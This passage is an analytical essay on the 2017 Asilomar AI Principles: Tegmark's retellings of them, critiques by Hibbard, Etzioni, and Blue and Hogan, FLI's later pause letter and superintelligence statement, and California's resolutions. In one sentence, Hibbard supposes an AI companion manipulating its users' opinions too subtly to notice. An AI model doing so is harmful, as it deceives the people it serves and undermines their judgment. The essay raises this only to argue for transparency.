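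The written reports contain less evidence for the second half of his summary. Hassabis and Ray Kurzweil both spoke in favour of keeping AI safe, but Kurzweil stressed that technology alone was not enough, since even perfectly safe AI could serve a totalitarian government. The reports don't record a separate vote on safety research.

The panel was also a poor sample of the field. Musk and Tallinn had sponsored the conference, and Conn's programme lists Selman and Stuart Russell on the scientific organizing committee. Bostrom, Selman and Russell gave talks as winners of FLI grants. The other four of the nine panelists, Kurzweil, Hassabis, Harris and Chalmers, had none of these ties. On the *video* page of his website, Chalmers calls the panel "very male and very crowded" and says that, despite the cast, "it didn't really work".

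Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, spoke that morning on a different panel about human-level AI. He had already disputed Bostrom's account of expert opinion in an article arguing that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. That article drew a rebuttal in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. He said in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* that AI had a long way to go before people should worry about handing the world over to machines.

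Asilomar does not seem to have changed Etzioni's mind. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a later piece in which he called "AI eschatology without empirical canaries" a distraction from problems such as employment and discrimination. By canaries he meant early signs that powerful AI was approaching. The post also suggests he accepted that superintelligence would be incredibly dangerous if nobody did anything about it. He disagreed largely about timing and priorities, which neither Principle 19 nor Principle 21 settles.

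Weld's comments support Tegmark better. In 2016 he wrote a GeekWire column on "the real AI threat" (UW CSE, 2016), arguing that talk of extinction distracted from unemployment and urging the White House to focus on real dangers instead of "imaginary ones". After Asilomar he still thought other problems were more urgent, but he told the Future of Life Institute that it was important for some people to work on the problems of general AI and that he applauded support for their research. That is roughly what it means to treat the research as respectable. Walsh was also encouraged, though more measured than Tegmark. In Conn's *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017), he saw a real community starting to form and "some consensus around some of the interesting questions".

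### Hibbard's refusal and Tegmark's reply

Hibbard wanted a stronger list because he accepted that AI would transform human life. Under Principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and under Principle 8, AI used in judicial decisions should provide an explanation that a competent human can audit. Hibbard called these "much too narrow". He wanted developers to tell everyone the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. Otherwise, he argued, an AI companion could manipulate its users' opinions too subtly for them to notice, and Principle 7 is little help to people who do not know they have been harmed. He refused to sign because his signature would indicate that he accepted the omission of this requirement.

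His proposal would do well on both counts, because companies that guard trade secrets would oppose it and a developer who concealed what a system was for would plainly break it. He expected the objection that openness would help malicious developers, and replied that governments could detect secret AI projects by their heavy use of computing power and electricity and their need for data about the world. He also expected the objection that openness would sacrifice competitive advantage, and replied that the stakes were too high for that to decide the matter. These objections might well have kept his principle below 90% support at a conference with so many company researchers.

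Tegmark responds to complaints about vagueness and omissions by saying he hopes the list will be "a starting point for more detailed discussions" that eventually lead to sensible strategies and policies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did try to start those discussions. On its page *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, FLI links to 15 interviews with researchers and to articles on individual principles, and invites readers to disagree politely. FLI itself published Weld's and Lin's criticisms.

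This is a fair defence of leaving a word like "commensurate" undefined in a first draft. It is harder to reconcile with the claim about "real teeth", because it relies on later policies to bind anyone. Lin told Conn that norms and principles were much better than nothing, but that if they were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

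## How Tegmark retold the story and how others received it

### Three principles on the TED stage

In 2018 Tegmark gave a 17-minute TED talk. He covered the Asilomar conference, which fills much of the epilogue, in a single sentence. According to the transcript in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he said the meeting had produced 23 principles, which over 1,000 AI researchers and "key industry leaders" had since signed. He left out the vote, the 90% rule and the rejected principle on consciousness. He then described three of the principles, each in wording that differed from the list.

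Principle 18 is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". In the transcript, Tegmark wants to avoid "an arms race and lethal autonomous weapons", which would cover the weapons themselves. The "and" may be a slip of the tongue or a transcriber's error, but his next remarks also support avoiding the weapons themselves. He praises biologists and chemists for pushing successfully for bans on biological and chemical weapons, and says that most AI researchers want to "stigmatize and ban" lethal autonomous weapons. A ban is a much stronger demand, because two governments could avoid an arms race by agreeing to limit how many such weapons they own while both keep some. Tegmark may have been right about what most researchers wanted, but the principle that people approved at Asilomar is about the arms race.

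Principle 15 is that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". In his talk, Tegmark summarized this as "we should mitigate AI-fueled income inequality". But prosperity can be shared broadly while inequality grows. If AI doubled a poor family's income from $10,000 to $20,000 and tripled a rich family's from $100,000 to $300,000, both would share in the prosperity, but the rich family would earn fifteen times as much as the poor one instead of ten. Tegmark's explanation fits the original principle better than his summary does. He wanted people to divide the pie so that "everyone is better off", and near the end he described a good future as one where "the poor are richer, the rich are richer".

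Under Principle 2, investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, including questions in economics, law and ethics. Tegmark told the audience that "we should invest much more in AI safety research", and his examples were all technical, such as computers that resist hackers and machines that adopt human goals and keep them. By adding "much more", he turned the principle into the question that had split AI researchers almost evenly in the 2016 AI Impacts survey.

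Tegmark seems more likely to have fitted the principles to a programme he already had than to have simplified them for a 17-minute TED talk, since the original Principle 18 would have taken no longer to say. In NHPR's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), an essay that does not mention Asilomar, he had listed four steps with "broad support from AI researchers". The first three were to invest in safety research, ban lethal autonomous weapons, and ensure that AI-generated wealth makes everyone better off. At TED he presented much the same proposals, this time as principles with a thousand signatures.

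None of his three choices came from Principles 19 to 23, which he had used in the book to show that superintelligence was now a respectable topic. He discussed superintelligence at length, but relied on surveys of researchers' forecasts and on a recent opinion poll. He said most people in the poll wanted humanity to build superintelligence, but he did not tell the audience who had taken part.

### From agreement to prohibition

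When the book came out, Tegmark told PRI (2017), "I don't think we should try to stop technology. I think it's impossible." In March 2023 he organized an open letter in which FLI called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter exempted AI development in general, so it did not flatly contradict his earlier view, but he was now asking companies to stop some of their most important work.

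FLI used the Asilomar AI Principles to justify its request for a pause. As Blue and Hogan recount, the letter calls them "widely-endorsed" and quotes Principle 20, which holds that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and deserves "commensurate care and resources". FLI argued that nobody was taking such care, and that a pause would give laboratories and experts time to develop safety protocols. The principles can fairly be called widely endorsed, but the people who endorsed them in 2017 had not endorsed a pause. A person could agree with Principle 20 that advanced AI deserves great care and still believe that companies were already careful enough, or that a pause would achieve nothing.

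Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of the AI industry immediately objected that phrases in the letter like "human-competitive intelligence" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them. AI has since become far more capable, which weakens the objection about exaggeration but not the one about responsibility.

No pause followed, and Albergotti (2023) noted in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had instead sped up their adoption of AI. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, and that their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

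Principle 5 was meant to prevent such a race. Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among its signers. Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In his remarks to the Guardian, Tegmark blamed the competitive pressure that executives in general are under. If he is right, the agreement at Asilomar could have been sincere and still have changed little, because no company could safely slow down alone.

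Tegmark had already noticed another limit on the agreement in 2018. In *Max Tegmark*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that people from companies always insisted on discussion panels that there was nothing to worry about, and only academics sometimes expressed concern. He added that many people he knew in companies were just as concerned in private, but a chief executive would not want to go on record saying so. His account is hard to reconcile with the epilogue, which describes AI safety as a subject that researchers could at last discuss openly.

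FLI went further in 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably. FLI lists 134,015 signatures, more than twenty times as many as for the principles. In the epilogue, Tegmark took heart from a consensus that researchers had already reached, whereas the 2025 statement would require them to reach one before anyone could go ahead. Unlike Principle 23, the statement identifies whose agreement is needed, though FLI set no threshold comparable to the 90% rule.

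The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was also citing different evidence about public opinion. Tegmark had said in his TED talk that most people in his poll wanted superintelligence. In October 2025, FLI reported that three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. A person could hold both views, but the second finding supports a prohibition much more strongly.

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War in a dispute over fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark commended Anthropic and OpenAI for standing up for limits on both. But he said people's safety and rights should not depend on a company's own rules, and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. He also called for a ban on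 fully autonomous weapons in the US and worldwide. He had attributed that demand to most AI researchers at TED, but here he made it in his own name and did not cite the principles.

TechCrunch's *The trap Anthropic built for itself*, an interview from about the same time, traces his argument back to the decision by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others to promise to govern themselves responsibly while resisting binding regulation. The Asilomar AI Principles are also voluntary promises, so the same criticism applies to them. But FLI has not disowned them, and the description attached to its homepage still says it is "best known for developing the Asilomar AI governance principles".

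### Early praise and California's votes

Some of the first praise for the book came from people who appear in Tegmark's story. Davey (2017) reports in *Transcript*, the text of an FLI podcast, that Musk called it a compelling guide, and that Stephen Hawking and Ray Kurzweil recommended it as an introduction to "the most important conversation of our time". All three had signed the principles. GeekWire presented the book as a case for "mindful optimism", in contrast to both people who saw nothing to worry about and people who expected a nightmare like the *Terminator* films.

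The principles received their clearest official endorsement in California. In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, introduced ACR 215, a resolution supporting them as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. He stressed to Techwire that leading researchers had created the principles, that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed them, and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and records that the resolution passed the Assembly on June 25 and the Senate on August 30, with no votes against it in either house.

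The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced that California had "unanimously adopted legislation". This overstated the vote, because a resolution of this kind expresses an opinion and does not change the law. FLI acknowledged in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kiley said the endorsement would help reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI, so he evidently did not expect the principles to hold back the state's companies.

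In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on August 14, on its consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial items. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), which lists its status as "Failed", the resolution went to a Senate committee on August 23 and never left it. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as enacted on November 30, 2024, but that is the day the legislative session ended, and the resolution's history contains no Senate vote. California's Legislature has therefore endorsed the principles only once, in 2018.

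The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the resolution ACR 96, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), lists no organization that registered support or opposition. In May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies had joined researchers in warning that AI might cause human extinction, and the analyst wrote that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat". But the resolution contains Principle 21, on "catastrophic or existential risks", which Tegmark presented as having real force. The analyst overlooked this principle despite having copied it out in full a page earlier.

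Support for the principles did not lead to support for a pause, either. A separate resolution in 2023 urged the US government to impose the six-month moratorium proposed in FLI's letter, but CalMatters (2023) records no action on it after it went to a committee on May 11. That August, the Legislature adopted a resolution that, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023), committed it to examining and implementing a different set of principles, those in the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights".

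### Blue and Hogan's comparison with 1975

Blue and Hogan, two scholars at Canadian universities, reject both the principles and the way FLI produced them. Their argument starts from the 1975 Asilomar conference. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg had called for a moratorium on recombinant-DNA research until scientists understood the hazards better. The following February about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar to work out how the research could resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

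FLI took the steps in a different order, producing the principles first and calling for a pause six years later, when companies had strong commercial reasons to refuse. It also had no equivalent of the National Institutes of Health, whose grants gave biologists a strong reason to follow the rules.

Blue and Hogan do not think the 1975 conference is a good model, though. They agree with critics who say it let scientists define which risks mattered and left the public to defer to them. Many of its organizers met again in 2000 with ethicists, lawyers, historians and officials, and the group concluded that the model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarized for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. In 2017, FLI adopted a similar format in a field where companies were at least as powerful.

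Blue and Hogan's first charge is that FLI used the process to promote longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. The scientists of 1975 had kept to laboratory hazards they understood. In Blue and Hogan's view, FLI encouraged speculation about doomsday and utopia, which diverted attention from well-documented harms such as surveillance, deepening inequality, and racism and sexism in automated systems.

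Tegmark would accept part of this description, since he celebrates the new respectability of existential risk in the epilogue. But 18 of the 23 principles cover subjects other than longer-term issues, including privacy, liberty and the sharing of wealth. People who reject longtermism can also worry about existential risk, because a catastrophe that wiped out humanity would kill everyone now alive. Blue and Hogan place the danger in the distant future, whereas Tegmark told TED that most AI researchers expected human-level AI within decades. By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

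Blue and Hogan are more persuasive on some details of the text. Principle 12 gives people control over the data they generate, but does not mention data that others collect about them. Principle 3 calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers, and they ask what would make an exchange healthy, since conflict is a normal part of making policy. They are less careful when they say the principles assume AI will become superintelligent, because Principle 19 only warns against ruling it out.

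The evidence is strongest for their second charge, that FLI kept the public out. FLI published the talks and the principles afterwards, but people without an invitation could not shape the agenda. Blue and Hogan also point to the absence of prominent critics such as Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, who study the harm that existing systems do to disadvantaged groups. Blue and Hogan mistakenly say that over 1,000 people took part, and may have confused the participants with the people who signed later. The correct figure of about 150 strengthens their case, because it means the meeting was far more exclusive.

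Tegmark had already conceded the general point in December 2017, when he told the Michael Dukakis Institute that it was very important to broaden the conversation "beyond nerds like myself". On the Lex Fridman Podcast he also asked whether programmers were uniquely qualified to judge what would make people happy in the future, and said he wanted a "really inclusive conversation" about whose values AI should have.

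FLI took years to act on this when drawing up principles. In March 2026 a coalition that included the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups announced a declaration of 34 principles, which Tegmark helped coordinate (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. This is a much broader group than the one at Asilomar, although an endorsement from a union's leaders does not show that its members had any say in the text. Blue and Hogan would probably still want more, since they warn that public engagement can become an end in itself and replace real political struggle over AI.

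Their third charge is that the process strengthened industry's control. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference, while wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI coordinated the one in 2017. Blue and Hogan quote Berg's 2008 warning about scientific self-governance that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". They also read the 2023 letter as a plan that left AI companies in charge of shaping the rules.

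The charge doesn't fit FLI's aims well, given what FLI went on to do. Its 2023 letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause, and its 2025 statement called for prohibiting what some of those companies were openly trying to build. The charge is more convincing as a description of the principles' effect. A company's leaders could sign without giving anything up and appear responsible, and Tegmark himself now complains that AI companies promised to govern themselves while resisting binding rules. He and his critics have thus come to similar conclusions about self-regulation, but his priorities for the law are superintelligence and autonomous weapons, while Blue and Hogan want regulators to halt harmful uses of existing AI and want its profits to go to the public.
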